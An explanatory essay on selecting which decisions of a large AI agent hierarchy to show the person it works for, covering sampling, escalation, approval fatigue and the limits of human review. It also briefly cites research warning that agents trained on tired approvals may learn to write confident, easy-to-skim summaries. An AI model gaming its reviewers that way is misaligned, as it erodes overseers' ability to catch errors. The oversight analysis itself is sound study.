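# Choosing which decisions of an AI agent hierarchy to show the people it works for

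## What it means to show a principal a sample of decisions

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email, issuing a refund, changing a price or handing a task to another agent. Agents that hand tasks to other agents through several layers form an agent hierarchy, and the principal is the person or organisation they all work for. In a large hierarchy, the principal sees only a small fraction of the agents' decisions. Showing the principal a sample of decisions means choosing a few concrete ones, asking the principal to judge them, and using the answers to correct what every agent in the hierarchy is trying to do, including agents whose work nobody reviewed.

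The word "principal" comes from economics and the law of agency, which both study what happens when one party acts for another. Kolt (2026) applies both fields to AI agents and traces the problems to information asymmetry (the agent knows things the principal does not), discretionary authority and loyalty. Kolt also doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents that make opaque decisions very fast and at great scale. Even a loyal and willing agent may not know what its principal would want. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) grants that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human employees absorb the reasons behind an instruction through conversation and from the people around them, whereas somebody has to set those reasons out for an AI agent in advance.

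*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "principal" more widely, to mean any entity whose authority, identity, policy obligations or accountability matters when an agent uses a tool. The narrow sense is the useful one for choosing which decisions to show, because an agent that manages other agents only passes orders on. That agent's authority ultimately derives from a principal, as Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. An agent three layers down takes orders from another agent, but its principal is still a person or an organisation.

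An agent makes a decision when its instructions allow more than one option and it chooses one. Agents make many decisions because, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes, people now give them vague requests in ordinary language, which leave far more discretion than the fixed workflows of older automation did. A decision need not involve an action. For example, an agent may turn down a refund just by leaving the money where it was.

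Intent is what the principal wants, including what they would want if they saw a case they had not considered, so it is wider than any set of instructions. A shop owner who has written "be generous to loyal customers" may never have thought about the loyal customer who sends back half of everything she buys, but would have a view if shown that customer's account. Foster describes an agent's goal as a desired future state, usually expressed in everyday language and only partly specified. Intent also covers the unspecified part.

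Surfacing means bringing a concrete decision to the principal's attention, by any route. A case is one decision, real or hypothetical, in whatever form someone presents it to the principal. A ruling is the principal's answer to a case. A ruling about one late return settles only that return, unless someone keeps the ruling on record and the agents apply it to later decisions of the same kind. It then becomes a standing decision. A decision type is a group of decisions similar enough for one ruling to govern them all.

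### A retailer with 555 agents

Suppose the owner of an online retailer directs 5 agents, responsible for pricing, purchasing, customer service, marketing and delivery. Each of the 5 directs 10 others, and each of those 50 directs 10 more, for a total of 555 agents. If each agent makes 20 recorded decisions a day, the hierarchy makes 11,100, and an owner who judges 30 a day sees about one in 370. At a minute per decision, judging 30 takes half an hour, and judging all 11,100 would take 185 hours.

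If the 30 decisions are picked at random, about 27 will come from the bottom layer and two or three from the middle one. A decision by one of the top 5 agents, whose choices shape all the other agents' work, will appear only about once every four days. On average, the owner will see a decision from any particular agent every 18 or 19 days.

The figures are invented, but the arrangement is plausible. Claude Code, a coding tool, by default allows three layers of agents below the user's conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. OpenClaw, a personal agent with access to its user's computer and accounts, lets agents delegate to a depth of five. By default, the two tools run at most 20 and 8 agents at once, far fewer than 555, though users can change these settings. As for the trade, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) put 18 models in charge of a simulated online shop for five runs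 each and recorded, among other things, the returns that their pricing caused and the money they lost to refunds.

The number 30 is also an assumption. Researchers have measured how many cases a person can judge before approval fatigue sets in, which is the decline in care as they approve request after request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "oversight saturation", in which review becomes reflexive well before anything visibly fails. But no plausible number is close to 11,100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of actions, and calls instead for human decisions at defined points.

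The owner sees a selection of decisions whether or not anyone designs one. In an interactive Claude Code session with nested agents, for instance, the user receives only the topmost agent's summary and permission requests from any of the agents. The user learns what happened two layers down only to the extent that the summary includes it. Even when people can look at more, they often don't. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers reviewing agents' work skimmed it, used the agent's plan as a proxy for what the agent had done, and took passing tests to mean the code was correct. The paper describes these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. But they are still ways of choosing what to look at, and they favour whatever is easy to look at.

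The retailer's 555 agents can probably coordinate without a human manager, but they can only guess what the owner wants until they have some evidence from the owner. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) describes the thousands of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI in September 2026, exchanging about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Mollick argues that no manager had to decide which messages mattered because the agents organised themselves, and this seems right. But the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on what OpenAI would prefer, whereas whether a shop should take back a pair of boots three days after the deadline depends on what its owner wants.

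### Four routes to the principal

An agent can bring a decision to the owner by escalating it or by asking a clarifying question. A sampler or a selector can also show the owner a decision. It works on the owner's behalf from outside the agents and doesn't depend on any of them noticing that something is wrong. The owner could learn about the late boots in any of these ways.

An agent escalates a decision by passing it upward instead of making it, as when the customer-service agent handling the boots sends up the choice between paying and refusing. Where escalated decisions go affects how many the human must review. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, sends every request for review to the human at the root of the tree, and no parent agent may approve a request from an agent below it. In Scarab's *Hierarchy and Escalations*, by contrast, a parent agent may approve, deny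 or reroute a request, and only the agent at the top of the tree takes any to the human. If each of the retailer's agents escalates one of its 20 daily decisions, the owner gets 555 requests a day under AESP's rule. Under Scarab's, the owner gets 15 if every managing agent settles nine in ten of the requests it receives.

The owner can manage fifteen escalations but not 555. But agents have then settled the other 540 decisions on their own reading of what the owner wants, and the owner never learns how. People can gradually lose influence this way, even over AIs that are aligned with them. Escalation under either rule works well for decisions that an agent can recognise as doubtful or dangerous, and it also holds the action back until someone answers. It is only as good as the agent's calibration, which is how closely the agent's confidence matches how often it is right, so an agent that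 is confidently wrong about late returns will not escalate them.

When an agent asks a clarifying question, it keeps the decision but requests something its instructions leave open, such as how strict the 30-day limit is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that could have come from the retailer. One agent is building a checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, while a second agent asks which time zone defines a business day. Both have stopped work until the same person answers. Clarifying questions suit gaps that an agent notices before it acts, and an early answer can prevent a long run of wrong decisions, but each question interrupts the person. *The Decision Packet* (2026) counts fourteen separate questions from an agent during one small link-checking job. It finds all of them legitimate, but judges that a clear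 standing instruction could have made some of them unnecessary.

Agents bring people many things that have no bearing on intent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval in 11%. Another 33% of stops were for test results and other diagnostic information, or for missing credentials and access. Supplying a password, for example, lets the agent continue without the user having ruled on anything.

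*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) shows how much a person sees when they rely only on agents to raise matters with them. Groth had one orchestrating agent per software project, which created and coordinated threads of work. Each thread had a coloured mark in its title if it had something ready for a decision, needed input or was stuck, though Groth later dropped the marks. Groth could find every thread waiting for a person by glancing down the list, but a thread in which an agent had settled a question wrongly without raising it would have carried no mark.

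A sampler is a program that draws decisions from the record at random. If it draws the decision about the boots, the owner sees it after the event, as one ordinary decision among the day's 30. The sampler draws from a list of recorded decisions, called a sampling frame, and can never draw a decision that is missing from it. Anthropic's study used a random sample of 998,481 calls that agents made to their tools. The unit on the list matters because, as Anthropic points out, a deployment that makes many calls in a row takes up more of the sample than one that reaches its goal in a few. A sampler is useful for learning what the hierarchy ordinarily does and how often it goes wrong, including in decisions that no agent flagged, but it is poor at turning up anything rare.

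In query selection, a selector chooses the next case so that the ruling reveals as much as possible about intent. It may invent a case if the record holds nothing suitable. Suppose the agents already know that the owner would pay on day 31 and refuse on day 90. The selector might then present a return on day 45, whether or not any customer has made one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the problem as how to "elicit human judgment where it changes the decision boundary", which is the line between cases where an agent would do one thing and cases where it would do another.

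Cases chosen by a selector can't be used to estimate how often the agents are wrong. If the owner disagrees with the agents on 12 of 30 selected cases, this doesn't mean that 40% of the day's 11,100 decisions were wrong, because the selector favors doubtful decisions. If the 30 decisions had been drawn at random, the same 12 disagreements would support a rough estimate. The selector also relies on existing assumptions about what the owner might want, so it will not identify a kind of decision as informative if those assumptions don't cover it.

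### Catching a bad decision and learning what the owner wants

Showing a principal a decision can serve two purposes. The principal can catch a bad decision and reverse it, or the agents can learn something new about what the principal wants. People tend to call both "oversight" without distinguishing them, but the two purposes require showing different decisions.

Suppose an agent refunds $640 for a pair of boots that cost $64. This is an excellent case to show the owner for catching errors, because the decision is certainly wrong and reversing it recovers $576. But the owner's ruling teaches the agents nothing about the owner's intent, since every agent in the hierarchy could have predicted it. The owner does learn that some agent mishandles decimal points, and will want somebody to fix it, but that concerns the agent's competence rather than the owner's intent.

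Now let the agent pay the correct $64, on a return that arrives 33 days after delivery under a policy of 30. There may be nothing here to catch, since the owner might well approve, and at worst the shop is out of pocket by the price of some boots. But suppose the hierarchy handles 40 slightly late returns a day, the agents have been paying them all, and they think it an even chance that the owner would rather they refused. Put the average cost of paying one that the owner would have refused at $10. The value of catching a mistake in this one decision is then half of $10, or $5. The value of information, which is how much better the agents would be expected to act if they had an answer, is half of 40 times $10, or $200 for every day that the ruling stands. The general form is simple enough:

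- value for catching an error = chance that the decision is wrong × loss that a reversal would prevent
- value for learning intent = chance that the ruling changes what the agents do × gain per decision × number of later decisions it governs

The $640 refund scores $576 by the upper line and zero by the lower one. Some cases score high on both, such as a large, doubtful refund of a kind that comes up every day, but there is no reason to expect the two rankings to agree in general.

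The purposes also differ in timing. To catch an error, the owner must see the decision while it can still be undone, or preferably before it takes effect. For learning, an old or invented case is fine. The Singapore Consensus recommends using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to choose where humans should decide, which are criteria for catching errors. Even for that purpose, they may select too many decisions. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. If the same share held for the retailer's decisions, about 89 a day would be irreversible, three times as many as the owner can look at. The true figure would probably be higher, because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

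An owner who can give 30 rulings a day has to decide which cases to rule on and how few rulings would be enough. Asking how few makes little sense for catching errors, because the 11,070 decisions the owner did not see stay as the agents left them, and each case dropped from review is a lost chance to catch an error. The question is useful for learning the owner's intent, since one ruling on late returns can govern 40 decisions a day until the owner changes their mind, and a second ruling on the same point adds almost nothing.

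## Why written instructions leave intent unsettled until cases are seen

One ruling can govern 40 late returns a day only if the owner would rule much the same way next month. That depends on how the owner reached the ruling. They may have reported a preference they already had, or formed one while looking at the boots. Or neither paying nor refusing may have been better, and the owner simply committed to one. Each possibility gives a different reason why written instructions leave intent unsettled, and each implies a different number of cases the owner needs to see.

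### Reporting, constructing and committing

Economists usually assume that people already have their preferences before they face a choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies the same assumption in work on AI, where researchers model people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and argues against basing alignment on it. If the assumption is right, instructions are incomplete only because nobody writes down everything they want. The owner would already know what to do about boots that sat in a courier's depot for five days, and the policy would say just "30 days" because nobody had asked about such a case.

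Even when a person's preferences are completely fixed, written instructions can leave much unsettled until cases are seen. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) simulated four people moderating an online forum or restaurant reviews, each following unchanging if–then rules. One, for example, rejected all profanity, while another allowed harsh language but not threats. A language model working from the starting instructions matched these people's judgments on only about 40% of 20 real texts. Random guessing would have done better on a yes-or-no question, so the texts were presumably hard. But the simulated people had no doubts about any of them, so all the errors must have come from the instructions and the model.

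Psychologists have good evidence that real people are often less settled than this. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews a series of experiments that began with simple gambles. In one, at a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average. People first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

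Slovic's explanation is that people attend to different things when they answer the two questions. A person naming a price starts from the amount they could win, since both are in chips, and doesn't adjust it downward far enough. A person choosing between bets gives more weight to the chance of winning. There is no more reason to treat one answer as the real preference than the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding by controlling for 13 possible flaws, but still found the reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. This offers some hope of learning stable preferences from rulings, but it doesn't show that the traders recovered a preference they had held all along. They may just have learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties.

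On this view, people often construct a preference as they answer. Slovic quotes a remark that those who ask about values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, which describes only some of the owner's choices. Someone who has run a shop for 15 years probably has a view on late boots. But no employee ever offered 200 discounts in an afternoon to customers who threatened to leave, so the owner may not yet have a view on whether an agent should make such offers, and can't put one in the instructions until they do.

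In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when the options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, and even a fully informed person with clear values would find neither better overall. The retailer, for example, might take almost anything back and charge more, or accept returns only within 30 days and charge less. If these policies were equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as a saving of $10 a year, would make it the better choice. If the owner still finds neither better after that improvement, the policies weren't equally good.

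Chang argues that a person may toss a coin when options can't be compared, or when the only difficulty is a vague word, but that the merits of the options never license a coin toss in a hard choice. This seems too strict for one pair of boots, but more plausible for the returns policy of a whole business, where the owner's answer reflects what kind of shop it is. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang thinks people resolve hard choices by committing or by drifting. A person who commits puts themselves behind some feature of an option and so gives it value it didn't have before, while a person who drifts picks an option on purpose without standing behind it. If an owner commits to generous returns, the marketing and delivery agents can also learn something from the ruling. If the owner drifts, the ruling only settles who pays for the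 boots, but the record looks the same in both cases.

Chang would therefore involve people in the hard choices. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that uses simplified models to build systems that flag a hard choice and let people say which values matter most. Their answer shapes the outcome and the algorithm's later decisions. In recruitment, for example, a hiring committee would step in when two candidates were on a par.

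It is hard to get an agent to detect such a choice. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents which optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to tell when options are incommensurable, and that adding a human to the loop is not enough in many settings. An agent that scores both returns policies will nearly always find that one scores higher, so it will have no reason to escalate the decision. Until designs like Chang's work outside simplified models, a sampler or selector is more likely than the agents to bring such a choice to the owner.

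If the principal is an organisation, somebody must also have the authority to decide on its behalf. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed 10 people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models. The experts contributed requirements, but developers or project leads usually decided which ones to adopt. One interviewee described colleagues picking the requirements they thought the model could meet. Rulings gathered this way record what the project leads found practical, which may differ from what the organisation wants.

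### Adjusting rules and judgments to each other

Whichever account is right, the owner needs a way to use cases to improve the instructions. The philosopher John Rawls described such a method for ethics and called its end point reflective equilibrium. A person starts with general principles and fairly confident judgments about particular cases. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever they are less willing to keep, and they continue until the two fit together. Rawls also wanted the person to consider rival principles rather than only refine their original ones.

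Suppose the owner has written "no refunds after 30 days". They see the case of the boots from the courier's depot, want to pay, and change the rule so that days in transit don't count. Next they see a customer who posted a parcel on day 29 by the slowest service. The new rule entitles this customer to a refund, and the owner dislikes that. They can narrow the rule to delays the customer didn't cause, or keep it because they decide their irritation is a poor reason to refuse anyone.

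Philosophers object to reflective equilibrium because people who start from different judgments may reach different views, each coherent but some of them wrong. The objection matters less here than in ethics, because the agents are trying to act only on their owner's view. But the same owner could still settle on different policies depending on which cases they see.

Lee and Kahng built software that works in a similar way. For example, if a bank's chatbot is told to discuss only financial matters, the software generates a question that the instructions don't clearly allow or forbid, such as how to look after a credit score while applying for jobs, and shows the user the chatbot's refusal. The user marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason. The software then writes three similar questions to test whether the reason applies more widely, proposes a change to the instructions, and runs the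 new version on every case the user has judged so far. In their controlled study with 16 people, this produced more detailed instructions than a baseline tool did, with explicit boundaries and examples, and a closer match between what people intended and what the model did. But the procedure mostly revises instructions to fit people's judgments about cases, while Rawls's method is equally open to the possibility that the rule was right and the judgment was wrong.

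### How people's criteria change when they see cases

In a 2024 study, researchers watched nine experienced developers grade a language model's output, which for most of them was lists of names extracted from tweets. The developers needed criteria in order to grade, but they worked out many of the criteria by grading, a problem the researchers called criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

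Some of this drift may reflect lowered standards rather than discovery. Two of the developers at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns. They may have realised that the first standard was needlessly strict, or they may have settled for what the model could do. An owner who sees only what the agents already do could lower their standards in the same way.

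In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues separated the criteria people write before seeing output from those they write afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs. For each of three requests, such as one for weight-loss advice, participants read the request and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different models and spent about 15 minutes revising and adding to their criteria.

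The second stage produced about as many criteria as the first. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had seen answers, and then they wrote an average of 4.2 each. One added a ban on paleo diets and carb cycling after a model recommended them. So even trained professionals, when asked what they wanted, left out a good deal that they cared about once they saw it. The study had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes without seeing answers, so some of the additions might have come from the extra time alone, though the ban on paleo diets is very unlikely to be one of them.

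*Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) measured how much people changed their own rules. Fourteen people wrote down who should be allowed to use shared devices in places they knew, such as an office speaker or a home network. They then drew their rules, answered a system's questions about gaps, and considered short invented scenarios. Ten of the 14 made a vague condition exact, for instance by changing "12 hours" to 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays. Five reversed or revised a preference. After considering a scenario about a friend of a friend, one participant replaced "friends" with friends they had explicitly approved.

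Many of the changes were still there when participants later wrote out their preferences from memory, which suggests that they had adopted the changes as their own. However, much of the change came before the scenarios, from drawing and from the system's questions. For five people, the scenarios changed nothing but confirmed that they had meant what they wrote.

If cases change what people want, the same person might also answer the same case differently later. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea in both rounds without telling them. Agreement between a person's two ratings of that idea was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 would be perfect. Ratings ran from 0 to 10, and a person's rating had to move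 by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. Yet Zhang, Wang and Chen detected no change in how much weight participants gave to originality, clarity and the other qualities they rated.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and let it choose ideas for the second. Its new choices scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the repeated idea's rating had risen by 0.44, so correcting for that rise left no gain. They interpret this as drifting standards, though noise seems at least as good an explanation, because the average rise was not statistically significant and the length of the gap between rounds made no detectable difference. The difference matters because averaging removes noise, while an owner whose standards have changed needs to be asked again.

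### The argument for relying on rules and inference

Even if all this is true, showing the owner cases might mostly waste their time, because capable agents already fill most gaps sensibly. They can read the owner's old emails, refunds and complaints, and they know how shops generally behave. When Lee and Kahng had a model invent ordinary inputs for their simulated moderators, only 3% exposed a mistake, compared with 64% of the inputs designed to be doubtful. Written rules also do well. *ZORO* (2026) presents a tool that makes coding agents follow a developer's rules and show evidence that they did. In its study, 12 users carried 56 rules over from one task to another. The agents applied 43 correctly as first written. The users refined the other 13 after seeing them misapplied, and 12 of those then worked.

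Rules also take less work overall when a question comes up often. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules, such as a speed limit, with standards, such as a duty not to drive too fast. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to decide its content in advance, but less work each time somebody applies it. If the owner needs 20 minutes to write a rule about late returns and one minute to rule on each return, the rule saves time after the first 20 returns.

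Cases can also mislead. An owner who sees a widow returning her late husband's boots on day 60 may relax the deadline for everyone, while a written rule at least makes the owner think about the other 39 returns. Szymanski and colleagues found a similar but milder effect. After reading the models' answers, experts, ordinary users and the models all began writing criteria about features those answers happened to have, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. Seeing the answers may have narrowed what people thought about.

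These are good reasons not to bring the owner ordinary decisions, which make up most of the day's 11,100, but they are weaker reasons for never showing cases. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left unstated. Today's models surely meet more, but in the study underspecified prompts were also twice as likely to get worse when the model or the wording changed, sometimes losing more than 20 percentage points of accuracy. An owner who relies on the agents' guesses may find that the shop's returns policy has changed because a supplier updated a model. Writing everything down did not reliably solve the problem, because models had trouble following long lists of requirements and the requirements sometimes conflicted.

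An agent can't infer a preference the owner hasn't yet formed or a commitment they haven't yet made. It may correctly predict what the owner would say, but the owner has no such view until they say it. Even when a view exists, a model can learn the wrong thing from the same material. After reading the same answers about breakfast cereal, one model recommended that they explain the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted them to leave the term out.

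Kaplow's argument assumes that the person writing the rule knows what it should contain. Looking at cases is one way to find out, and a ruling that becomes a standing decision is already a small rule. In *ZORO*, users wrote rules first, then looked at cases where the rules had failed and made rulings on them.

### What each account implies for the number of cases

If the owner has a fixed preference and reports it accurately, a few cases can be enough. For example, if they would pay on day 31 and refuse on day 90, with a single cut-off in between, six well-chosen cases are enough to find the exact day. If the preference is fixed but the reports are noisy, the owner has to judge some cases more than once. With agreement of 0.59 between two ratings, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.81, provided the variation is pure noise.

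If the owner forms the preference while deciding cases, there may be no existing cut-off to find. They might settle on one policy if the first case is a sympathetic customer on day 45, and on another if it is a suspicious customer on day 80. More cases can make the policy more detailed and coherent, but they don't bring it closer to an answer that existed beforehand. It is reasonable to stop when new cases no longer make the owner want to change the rule, though the rule may need review when the business changes.

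One ruling is enough for a hard choice if the owner commits to it. Asking again and averaging the answers would make no sense, because a different answer would be a change of commitment rather than a second measurement. So the number of rulings needed depends on how many hard choices the business faces, which nobody can know in advance.

The owner's 30 cases a day will probably include all of these, and a single ruling isn't enough to tell which kind it is. Asking the owner whether they would defend the ruling as a policy can help distinguish a commitment from a drift. Slipping an old case back in a few weeks later, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives a rough idea of how long the agents can rely on the answer.

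## Setting how many decisions a person is asked to judge

Nothing so far justifies giving the retailer's owner 30 cases a day rather than 10 or 300. In half an hour, the owner could judge 30 cases at a minute each or 300 at six seconds each. Which is better depends on how much the owner notices at each speed and how quickly approval fatigue sets in.

### How much people notice when they approve requests

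By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic switched most individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that checks each action before it runs) handles most approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that compared the classifier with people.

A research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts,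 while the classifier did equally well throughout.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the classifier had let through. Both caught another 137, and both missed 110. Adding a human check of every command to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers missed five in six of the dangerous commands even early on. Many probably never read the prompts closely, since nearly all prompts are harmless. Fatigue may explain why the share they caught later fell from 17% to 5%, but perhaps not the whole fall, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly all along.

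The trial has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a real project. The only bad decisions they faced were plainly dangerous commands, which are quite unlike a doubtful refund. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Separately, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

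Independent evidence suggests that people stop reviewing when they get too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that in practice let it run almost any command without asking. An owner asked to judge too many cases may likewise stop judging them at all.

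People who stop approving each action may still be supervising. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting instead of approving each action may work well for someone watching one agent, but the retailer's owner can't watch 555 agents.

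### Why people reject more plans than permission requests

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan comes before the work starts and describes what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt interrupts the work to show a line of code.

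Plans may also be wrong more often, because each one contains many choices. If a plan contains 16 choices and the user would object to each 3% of the time, independently of the rest, they will object to at least one choice in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). So the gap could arise even if people took no extra care. Both explanations are probably partly right. An experiment could separate them by planting the same bad step in a plan and in a permission prompt, and comparing how often people notice it.

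Under either explanation, showing the owner plans looks like a good use of their time for learning what they want. If Claude Code's rates held for the retailer, the owner would disagree with plans 13 times as often as with single decisions, so plans would yield more disagreements per minute unless each took more than 13 times as long to judge. If a plan took five minutes to judge and a single decision took one, half an hour would produce two or three disagreements from six plans, or about one from 30 single decisions. But an owner who approves a plan for the spring sale still doesn't know what the agents did once the sale began, so some of the owner's review time should go to decisions the agents have already made.

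### What Anthropic found among its own staff

Even people whose job is largely to direct agents can't keep up with them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in employees' interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. This figure adds up the hours of all subagents, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour week for each employee, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to 1.

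Waiting for a person nevertheless took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work" on managing agents, such as building tools to monitor them, also rose from 10% to 22%.

Many employees could not have read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, estimates how long staff in each department would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. These figures don't include time to judge whether anything was wrong.

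Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The question applies to the retailer too. If an agent waits until tomorrow to learn which supplier of shoelaces the owner prefers, the delay may do no harm, whereas a customer waiting for a refund may need an answer today. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents asked for trivial help as urgently as if someone were bleeding. An owner who tries to keep every agent working will let the agents determine how many decisions the owner has to judge. The queue model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that a reviewer with a growing backlog will pass more doubtful work without checking it.

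Better agents may not reduce the number of errors people need to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. People are also disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so each remaining error is harder to catch.

### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

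Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents does lasting damage as well as causing fatigue, which a night's sleep may cure. People who hand over a task practise it less and lose track of its context, so they become worse at judging it. This matters most in rare and difficult cases, where the agent is most likely to need them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. If developers train agents on tired people's approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and people will then check even less.

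Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. In their view, better explanations and logs help but are not enough, because explanations can create unwarranted trust and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

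The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Some of the evidence for damage is self-reported, and the brain recordings that Mitchell and colleagues cite come from people writing essays with language models. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often, which may be a sign that people adapt, though people who stay for 750 sessions may be unusual.

Still, the risk matters for the retailer. The owner is unlikely to forget what kind of shop they want, but may lose track of the facts behind that preference. After a year without reading a complaint, they may not know that customers now wait two weeks for a courier to collect a parcel. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The owner could handle a few returns personally each week, which would take time from the budget but help them make their other rulings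 with better information.

### Thirty careful rulings or three hundred quick ones

A reviewer can sometimes protect better by seeing fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares someone who gets five requests a day and reads them all with someone who gets 500 and approves a malicious one out of habit. How far this holds for the retailer depends on the catch rate, the share of bad decisions the owner notices.

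Suppose the owner, paying full attention, would reject 2% of the decisions in a random sample, and never rejects one they would want to approve. For quick rulings, the table uses the trial's catch rates of 17% for the first 50 cases and 5% for the rest, which average 7% over 300 cases. For careful rulings, it uses a catch rate of 80%, which is an assumption that no experiment supports. The table also includes an owner who sees only 30 cases but reads them no more carefully than the testers did early in their sessions.

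| Over 100 days | 30 careful a day | 300 quick a day | 30 quick a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions shown | 60 | 600 | 60 |
| Caught | 48 | 42 | 10 |
| Approved by mistake | 12 | 558 | 50 |

The careful owner catches only slightly more errors, and would catch fewer if their catch rate were below 70%. Judging fewer cases without reading them more carefully is the worst of the three options. Reducing the number of cases is therefore worthwhile only if the owner spends the extra time on each one.

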